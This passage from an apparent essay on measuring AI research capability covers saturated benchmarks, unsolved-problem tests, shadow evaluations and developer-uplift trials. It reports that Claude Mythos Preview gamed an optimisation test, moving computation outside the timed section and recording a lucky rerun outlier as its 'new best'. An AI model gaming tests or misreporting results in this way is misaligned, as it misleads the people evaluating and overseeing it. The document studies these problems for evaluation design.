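The figure holds only if every attempt succeeds, because METR can only use the times of successful attempts. If experts finished the new tasks as rarely as they matched RE-Bench's reference solutions, METR would need about eight attempts per task to get two successes, for a total of over 13,000 hours. At $300 an hour, the work would cost about $1 million if every attempt succeeded and about $4 million at the lower success rate. Those are large sums for a non-profit, but a leading AI company could easily afford them.

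Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle. METR found in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 32 hours in four to six months. METR would have to design the tasks, recruit the experts and check the scoring within that time. Even then, the newest model would pass about half of the new tasks, but ruling out a higher level of ability requires tasks that it mostly fails.

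Raising the longest tasks from 16 to 32 hours extends a suite's useful life by one doubling, or three to four months. Each further doubling of task length also doubles the expert hours needed to time people on the same number of tasks. To keep up for a year, METR would need 7 to 17 times as many expert hours per suite at the end of the year as at the start. More staff can't solve this indefinitely, because one person's attempt at a 1,000-hour task takes about half a year no matter how many others are working. Tasks of that length are five doublings above 32 hours, which models would reach in less than two years on either trend.

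Experts could estimate the times instead, as they already do for most of the long tasks. That is much cheaper, but it uses the least reliable numbers where the measurement is weakest.

### How Anthropic's suite stopped ruling things out

Anthropic ran its own tests of AI research and reported them in system cards, the documents on testing that it publishes with each model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic listed six tasks in its first research suite:

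- speeding up programs for graphics chips ("kernels")
- forecasting time series
- a text-based reinforcement learning problem
- training a language model
- reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot
- writing a new compiler

The card also covered a second suite, the hard problems from a public software benchmark and a survey of staff.

Anthropic used human working time to interpret these results, treating a 300-fold speedup on the kernels task as equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of what the system cards report about that model, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, it could have reported that the model was clearly below the 40-hour mark.

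Most of the other tests had also stopped being useful. *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the card's statement that the automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of safeguards than Anthropic applied when it released the model.

"Saturated" here means either that the model came close to a test's maximum score or that higher scores were no longer useful for the threshold. The kernels task was saturated in the second sense. It measures speedup, which has no maximum, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 399-fold, so the task still distinguished the two models. But Anthropic's comparison with human work stopped at 40 hours, and nobody had worked out what a 399-fold speedup implied about AI research that a 300-fold one did not.

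Anthropic continued to report the tasks for a time, and its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also published in February, includes the same six. But they were no longer its main evidence. That month Anthropic also published its *Risk Report* (2026), which makes a case about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research and pointed out that the finding about entry-level research work rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had saturated.

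The later documents rely more on comparisons between models. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy. According to a summary of *Section 2* of its system card, the assessment put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Comparison is practical for a model weaker than one already assessed, but it can't help with the strongest model, and if that model's assessment was wrong, the error carries over to every later comparison.

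In July, Anthropic discussed how Claude Opus 5 changed the analysis in its latest risk report, where the model fell on the trajectory of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and what internal measures showed.

The second risk report, published in August, covered February to July and kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, reads the rating as noticeably less confident than before. The clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One model in the report, "Model 2", was noticeably better at many internal tasks and scored roughly 1.5 points higher on the capability index than Claude Mythos 5, with wide error bars. Anthropic also said that Claude was significantly speeding up its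 research, but had not yet doubled its pace. Over nine months, the evidence had shifted from models' performance on set tasks to the speed of the whole company's work.

Tests like these can still show that a weaker model is below a threshold. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, combined automated benchmarks with expert probing and concluded that Amazon's model was below its thresholds, including one for automated AI R&D. METR reviewed the AI R&D results. A company whose model is well behind the leading ones can keep using an old test long after it has become too easy for them, provided that the company's model doesn't cheat and the company draws out its full ability.

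### What remains to measure after a full score

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of discarding a benchmark as soon as the top systems all score close to the maximum. They studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In the hardest version, the agent's only instructions for running the code are the paper authors' notes.

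The high scores first led Nadgir and colleagues to discover faults in the test. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough for anyone to notice. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent then solved all 39, and several others missed only one.

They also tried 19 tasks from other mixes of fields, mostly engineering and physics. The top agents again scored close to the maximum, so the new tasks were saturated too. The agents' ability was therefore not confined to the kinds of paper in the original set, which is good evidence that developers had not merely tuned them to one test.

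Agents with similar scores differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60 percent less than GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, though both solved 38 of the 39 tasks. Performance also depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 at a medium setting solved 95 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 51 percent with another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82 percent with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A developer who tests a model with a single scaffold could easily mistake a poor match between model and scaffold for a lack of ability, as Anthropic's two results on the kernels task also suggest.

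Nadgir and colleagues measured reliability by running five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent from run to run. The agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

Finally, five of the authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent, in random order. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true ratio may be higher, since 5 of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything except the setup steps reserved for people. The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study, and nobody verified that the reproduced results were correct, so the exact ratio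 deserves little weight. Still, the comparison provides some evidence of how much the agent speeds up real work, which a score of 38 out of 39 doesn't.

So saturated tests do carry further signal. Whether any of it could set a threshold above expert level depends on the measure.

Reliability matters for automation, but like accuracy, it cannot exceed 100 percent. If a project needs 50 steps in a row to go right, an agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes it about 60 percent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9 percent completes it about 95 percent of the time. These two agents score almost the same on an ordinary test, and telling such near-perfect scores apart takes a great many attempts and an answer key with far fewer mistakes than CORE-Bench had. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99 percent time horizon.

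Cost is a better candidate, because it can keep falling after accuracy has reached its maximum. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already mention cost in their thresholds for replacing researchers. Suppose an expert paid 100 dollars an hour needs eight hours for a task that an agent does for 20 dollars. By using the agent, a company can buy 40 times as much of that work for the same money. If the agent's cost falls by 60 percent, to 8 dollars, the company can buy 100 times as much. A developer could set a threshold at 100 times and say which safeguards apply there, without needing anyone better than the best human.

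A threshold based on cost at a fixed level of difficulty would have practical problems. Nadgir and colleagues found that cost depended heavily on providers' prices and on whether the software reuses earlier results, so a price change could move a model across the threshold without changing its ability. The more serious limitation is that this cost measures how much expert-level work a company can afford. An increase in that amount could justify tighter security or closer monitoring. But a system that can find a training method no expert would have thought of could cost the same per task as one that can't, and testers could tell them apart only by using problems that experts haven't solved.

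## Tests without a human reference solution

Problems that experts haven't solved have no answer key, so a tester has to grade the attempts another way. One option is to choose something a computer can measure, such as speed, and give credit for every further improvement.

### Optimisation without a maximum score

Anthropic runs a test of this kind on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026.

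Anthropic calls the newer result superhuman. That is fair as a comparison with one person's working day, but the human figure covers only that day. Unless somebody measures what a good engineer achieves in a month, it's unclear whether people could reach 52x with more time.

The size of the speedup is also hard to interpret. Anthropic warns readers not to anchor on it, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the starting code uses 1 percent of what the chip can do, the largest possible speedup for the same calculation is 100x, but if an engineer has already tuned the code to use 25 percent, the largest is 4x. So the score probably has a maximum after all, although nobody knows exactly what it is.

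Comparisons between models on the same starting code are more reliable. But a model can be far ahead on this task without being far ahead on others, as the results that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview show:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training speedup | 16.5x | 34x | 52x | 4x = 4–8 hours |
| Four-legged robot, score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
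| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 doubled the training speedup of Opus 4.5 but did slightly worse on the forecasting and compiler tasks. Mythos Preview improved on every task but fell short of the 40-hour mark on the compiler. These are all engineering tasks with automatic scoring, and if their scores are this loosely correlated, the training speedup can't be a good guide to how well a model chooses research directions.

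Anthropic did not use these scores to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed its AI research threshold. It relied mainly on daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. One of the failures Anthropic described came from optimisation work. After Mythos Preview had finished improving some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky timing. It then recorded an outlier about 1.4 percent faster than its stable median as its "new best". That wouldn't matter much to a 52-fold speedup, but it is poor research practice, and it could change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

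Cheating is a bigger problem for tests without a maximum score. A score above the maximum on an ordinary test is obviously wrong, but without a maximum, a trick and a brilliant discovery can both produce surprisingly high scores, and somebody has to understand the code to tell them apart. In the training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the calculation into a function outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded those cases, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts by hand.

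Anthropic has also used an automatic score on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score overstated the agents' progress on the underlying problem.

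A developer could easily set a threshold in advance, such as a 200x speedup on the training-speed task, but a speedup of practice code doesn't indicate which safeguards to add. A threshold based on the developer's actual training code would be better. Suppose a model, without human help, halved the cost of the developer's current best training method. If algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, as in Anthropic's own example, that would equal about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. The developer could promise a security review before it trained anything with the new method. However, it would have to pay for large training runs to confirm the saving, and the test would cover only efficiency.

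### Open problems with checkable answers

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test, built for the research organisation Epoch AI, that consists of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

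The conjectures are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one. A separate program then checks every step on a different machine image from the one the system used, so the system gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of the software.

Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with more money, and had solutions to five of the conjectures after spending over $220,000 in total.

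Nobody could have predicted which five problems would be solved. Erdős posed one of them in 1931, and it was probably his oldest problem still open. Astra disproved it in two of four attempts, once for $405. It disproved another in all six attempts, for as little as $47, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom describe as elementary. They had warned that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone has missed. Decades of human failure are therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is for an AI system.

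A failed attempt is even harder to interpret. The conjecture may be too hard for the model, or the model may have needed another $100. It may also have found a correct argument and failed to write it in Lean, which can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI solution to another Erdős problem that took up 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked an advanced result that the solution used.

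Even a score of zero on the whole set would not show that a model cannot solve such problems. A model that solved 3 percent of them on average would score zero out of 68 about one time in eight. Repeated failures on a conjecture also don't show that it will stay unsolved for long. At launch, Astra had completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least 12 conjectures that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solved within two months.

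Epoch AI notes that a model's failure on a problem is more informative once an earlier model has solved it. Over time, the cost of the cheapest AI solution could measure a problem's difficulty without human solvers. But published solutions end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends. Testers would then lose the problems whose difficulty they had learned. The remaining problems would tend to be harder, so a fixed score such as 5 percent would gradually indicate greater capability.

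Problems that ask for an object, such as a particular graph, have different weaknesses. Epoch AI has a set of 50 such problems, each with its own checking program. It estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of them have no solution of the required form. In July it removed two because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A mathematician has to confirm any answer that a program accepts before it counts towards the headline score, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

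A developer could fix a level on the Erdős set in advance, for example ten new solutions with a budget of $300 per problem attempted, and nobody could dispute a verified proof. The developer would need to choose the budget carefully, because at a 3 percent success rate a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which is very little for a large company. The link to safeguards would still be weak, because a system that is excellent at proofs may be ordinary at AI research. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the test covers solving problems but not finding them, which is often the harder part of research.

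A threshold could name an open problem whose solution would have a clear consequence. For example, if a model found a fast way to factor large numbers, its developer would know to restrict access, because much of the world's encryption relies on nobody having one. Such problems are much harder to think of in AI research, where solving a single problem rarely changes what the developer's next model can do in a way anyone could specify beforehand.

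### Research that nobody has published

Most questions in AI research have no answer that a program can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a new, unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would grade a submission to a leading conference. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

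The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access.

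The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work.

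Two papers is a very small sample, since a system that succeeded half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The result is more convincing than that suggests because neither paper scored close to acceptance. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A software fault also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released the reviews and some of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

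Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, so they used Opus 4.8. They also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found real-world data, which Opus 4.8 had mostly not used, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again produced nothing they considered a new contribution.

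Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, the best available evidence is Anthropic's reports on its own work. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. In September, it still put Claude Fable 5.1 well below them and reported that METR's external testing was consistent with this. A company has an interest in that conclusion, since the opposite would bring stricter obligations. Anthropic's November declaration relied on expected future models, so it doesn't directly contradict these findings.

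An external test of Mythos Preview was more favourable. The testers gave the model a machine learning task that the task's designers had solved but not published. It rediscovered four of the designers' five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Anthropic reports the result without saying which of its outside testers ran the task, but an online summary, *METR*, names METR.

The testers had no human baseline for finding the insights. From a simplified version of the task, they estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to do what Mythos Preview did. With only five insights, the gap between the models could easily be luck. If six finds were distributed at random across the ten chances, Mythos Preview would get four or more of them about one time in four. But the designers also read its work and considered it a significant step up. They thought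 the task might be unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave fast feedback on whether an idea worked.

Mythos Preview never found the last insight or completed the full task. The testers blamed lack of time, but also the model's poor judgement of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. Reviewers in the shadow evaluations criticised similar weaknesses. Since different people found these weaknesses in different models on different tasks, they are probably real.

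Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worked on the shadow evaluations. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they accept that agents can speed up narrow work with measurable results, such as making existing systems more efficient. But they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of research limits its overall speed. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the research as a whole would be less than twice as fast. On this view, the worry about running out of human comparisons is premature for open-ended research, because experts can still see that the AI is worse at it than they are.

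The disagreement is mostly about how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, a model could greatly accelerate AI progress while failing every shadow evaluation, so a developer could not use those failures to rule out the danger. Anthropic was less worried about this in April, when it argued that a dramatic acceleration would take either very broad ability or an extreme specialised ability that its staff would notice.

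Shadow evaluations would suit a threshold at expert level. A developer could commit in advance to stronger security once the original authors accepted, say, ten of 20 papers. The agents' use of the model would cost $60,000, at $3,000 per paper, though finding 20 willing research teams might be difficult. The method is less useful above expert level, because the highest rating is "strong accept" and people who have spent months on one approach may not recognise a better one. The rediscovery test has a firmer limit, because a model that finds all five insights and a sixth that the test's designers missed still scores five out of five.

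### When the work is beyond the judge

Expert judgement is unreliable even for work that the experts can follow. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also exploit this randomness by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

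Harder work adds a problem that averaging over more reviewers can't fix. One reviewer in the shadow evaluations complained that the agent's paper was so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. He knew the subject well enough to see that the paper had little substance. But if an agent had written the same way about a real discovery beyond his understanding, the paper would have read much the same to him. He could have asked for a clearer explanation or another experiment, but at some point he would have had to trust the agent or reject the work.

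Proof checking solves part of this problem. Nobody doubts that Astra's five solutions are correct, but people still need time to judge their importance. Four of Astra's attempts proved the same conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom think these proofs contain three distinct arguments, but they call their examination superficial and say a proper opinion will take longer. In First Proof, a similar project whose problems had known but unpublished solutions, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions written in ordinary mathematical language. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

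People can also overestimate a model's work at first. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. They were judging work in their own field and had full access to the records. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

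AI judges are cheaper, but their accuracy is hard to establish. The agents in the shadow evaluations could ask another AI to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws the human reviewers later raised, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the reviews don't show whether it recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

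Knowing how the work turned out can partly make up for a judge's limitations. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

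Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If detours made up one moment in ten, a model that won 64 percent of comparisons at detours and 20 percent at other moments would win about 24 percent overall. The judge also has hindsight only about what the researcher did, so it has to guess how a suggested experiment that nobody ran would have turned out. Its guesses are likely to be worst for the most original suggestions.

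A company could still set a threshold based on such judgements. For example, it might promise stronger safeguards once a panel preferred a model's research plans to those of the company's best scientists in 80 percent of comparisons. That would be a reasonable warning that human direction was losing its value, but it couldn't support a series of higher levels, because the preference rate can't exceed 100 percent. If the panel could no longer follow the plans, it could wait to see which ones worked. But a successful training method might have come from the model or from the people working with it, and measuring the model's contribution requires comparing what those people achieved with it to what they would have achieved without it.

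## Trials and workplace data on how much AI speeds researchers up

Uplift is how much researchers get done with AI divided by how much the same people would get done in the same time without it. A researcher who needs 12 hours for a task alone and 8 hours with AI has an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5. Measuring uplift doesn't require a reference solution or a human who can match the AI, but someone has to do the work without AI or credibly estimate how it would have gone, and that has become the hard part.

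### METR's two trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which work people do with AI, so the two sets of work should be alike in every other way. METR ran one between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

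The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it, an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, which would be an uplift of 1.25. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers one of 38 percent.

A trial at Google the year before had found that AI sped engineers up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same task, and those with AI features finished about 21 percent faster, with a wide margin of error. Both results may be right. The developers in METR's trial knew their code intimately, and AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding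 that AI slows programmers down in general, or that it would keep slowing down the developers in their trial.

The slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI because the models are several generations old. The gap between the effect the developers believed AI had and its actual effect still matters because companies often estimate uplift by asking their own staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The last column below converts the change in working time into uplift:

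| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

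METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

### Why the control group disappears

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours and the other three take one hour. The true uplift is 100/66, or about 1.5. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the testers see only tasks that go from ten hours to nine, and they measure an uplift of about 1.1.

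A better model then cuts three more tasks to one hour each. The true uplift rises to 100/42, or about 2.4, but the developer now withholds six tasks instead of three, so the uplift measured in the trial is still 1.1.

METR is considering several remedies. It could run shorter trials at higher pay, which would probably persuade more developers to accept working without AI. It could also set the tasks itself, as Google did, so that developers can't withhold any. Or it could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, although the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up.

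Set tasks seem the most promising, but their cost rises with uplift. At an uplift of 20, a task that takes one day with AI takes a working month without it, and the testers have to pay for that month. They can impose a time limit instead, as Nadgir and colleagues did in their reproduction study, but this caps the uplift they can measure. If an assisted session takes 15 minutes and unaided work is limited to three hours, the trial can't measure an uplift above 12.

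The people in the control group change as well. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has delegated most of their coding to AI for two years may be slower without it than they were before they had it. Their measured uplift would then rise even if the AI stayed the same.

For work above expert level, there may be no unaided time to measure. If a mathematician had used GPT-6 Astra to disprove the Erdős conjecture from 1931, the model would certainly have sped up the work, but calculating the speedup would require knowing how many more decades the problem would have taken without it.

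### Workplace records

Records of ordinary work let researchers study uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted each engineer's merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review and then added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

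The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own count of merged requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted AI yet, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which seems plausible, but there were few developers left to compare with, since only 113 of the 564 in the main analysis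 never adopted AI.

The extra output was probably real work. Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The company mostly filled the gap with automated reviews. Developers undid changes at the same rate as before, which is mildly reassuring, but that rate would not reveal faults that take a long time to surface.

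He and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of three Claude models released during the study, but could not. When they added an invented release in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. This is a serious limitation for a safety policy because a developer needs to know what its newest model can do, and these records show only what happened while a succession of models was in use.

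The size of the gain depends even more on what researchers count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked at autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. The table gives the output of developers who had adopted all three, as a multiple of what they would have produced with none:

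| What the developers produced | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

AI raised the number of commits by 180 percent, but the number of releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. Perhaps most of the additional apps were poor, or users need longer to discover good ones.

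Demirer and colleagues also had trouble finding a control group. Because so many developers who appear not to use AI now have AI tools privately, the researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. This method will stop working when the developers from a year earlier also had good AI tools.

Neither workplace study covered AI researchers. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software. It was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what engineers could spend on it. A leading AI company is at least as favourable to AI, but it is trying to build a better model, and writing code is only one step in doing so.

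### From one researcher to a whole company

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work go 12 times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 80/12 + 20, or about 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times faster. Even if AI cut the 80 days to zero, the remaining 20 would limit the overall speedup to 5 times.

The slow part of AI research might be waiting for a large training run to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions how long it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

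The same formula gives very different results once the slow part shrinks:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speedup of that share | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 times | 3.75 |
| 80% | 1,000 times | 4.98 |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 91 |

Overall uplift can therefore saturate, as test scores can. If an AI's speedup on its share of the work rises from 12-fold to 1,000-fold, the overall speedup rises by only a third. If the AI then learns to do most of the remaining work, the overall speedup jumps from about 5-fold to 91-fold. A company that relied on uplift for warning would see the figure level off and then rise sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues, from what it calls indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough.

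The calculation may be too generous in the meantime, because it assumes that people can spend the time they save on whatever is holding the project up. A company can't always turn a programmer into a reviewer or a designer of experiments. Demirer and colleagues work out what happens if the human effort at later stages stays fixed. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, economists call them substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, then even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the output of the next stage by no more than

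(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more code. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.8, the most that unlimited code can achieve is a factor of about 1.7, well below the 5 in the simple calculation.

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster, as several developers told METR. If a researcher used to spend 30 hours a week on experiments and 10 on code, and AI now lets her write code ten times faster, she could do her old week's work in 31 hours. Her uplift would be 40/31, or about 1.3. If she instead works the same hours and writes ten times as much code, her new week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so her uplift seems to be 130/40, or 3.25. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the speedup on her old work and the second measures it on her new work. The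 second counts all the additional code as worth the time it would have taken without AI, although she didn't think it was worth that time before. If a manager asks her how long this week's work would have taken without AI, an accurate answer gives the higher figure.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, guesses that a company's overall research output doubles only when the uplift to individual researchers reaches about 3.5.

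### Can research labour replace computing power?

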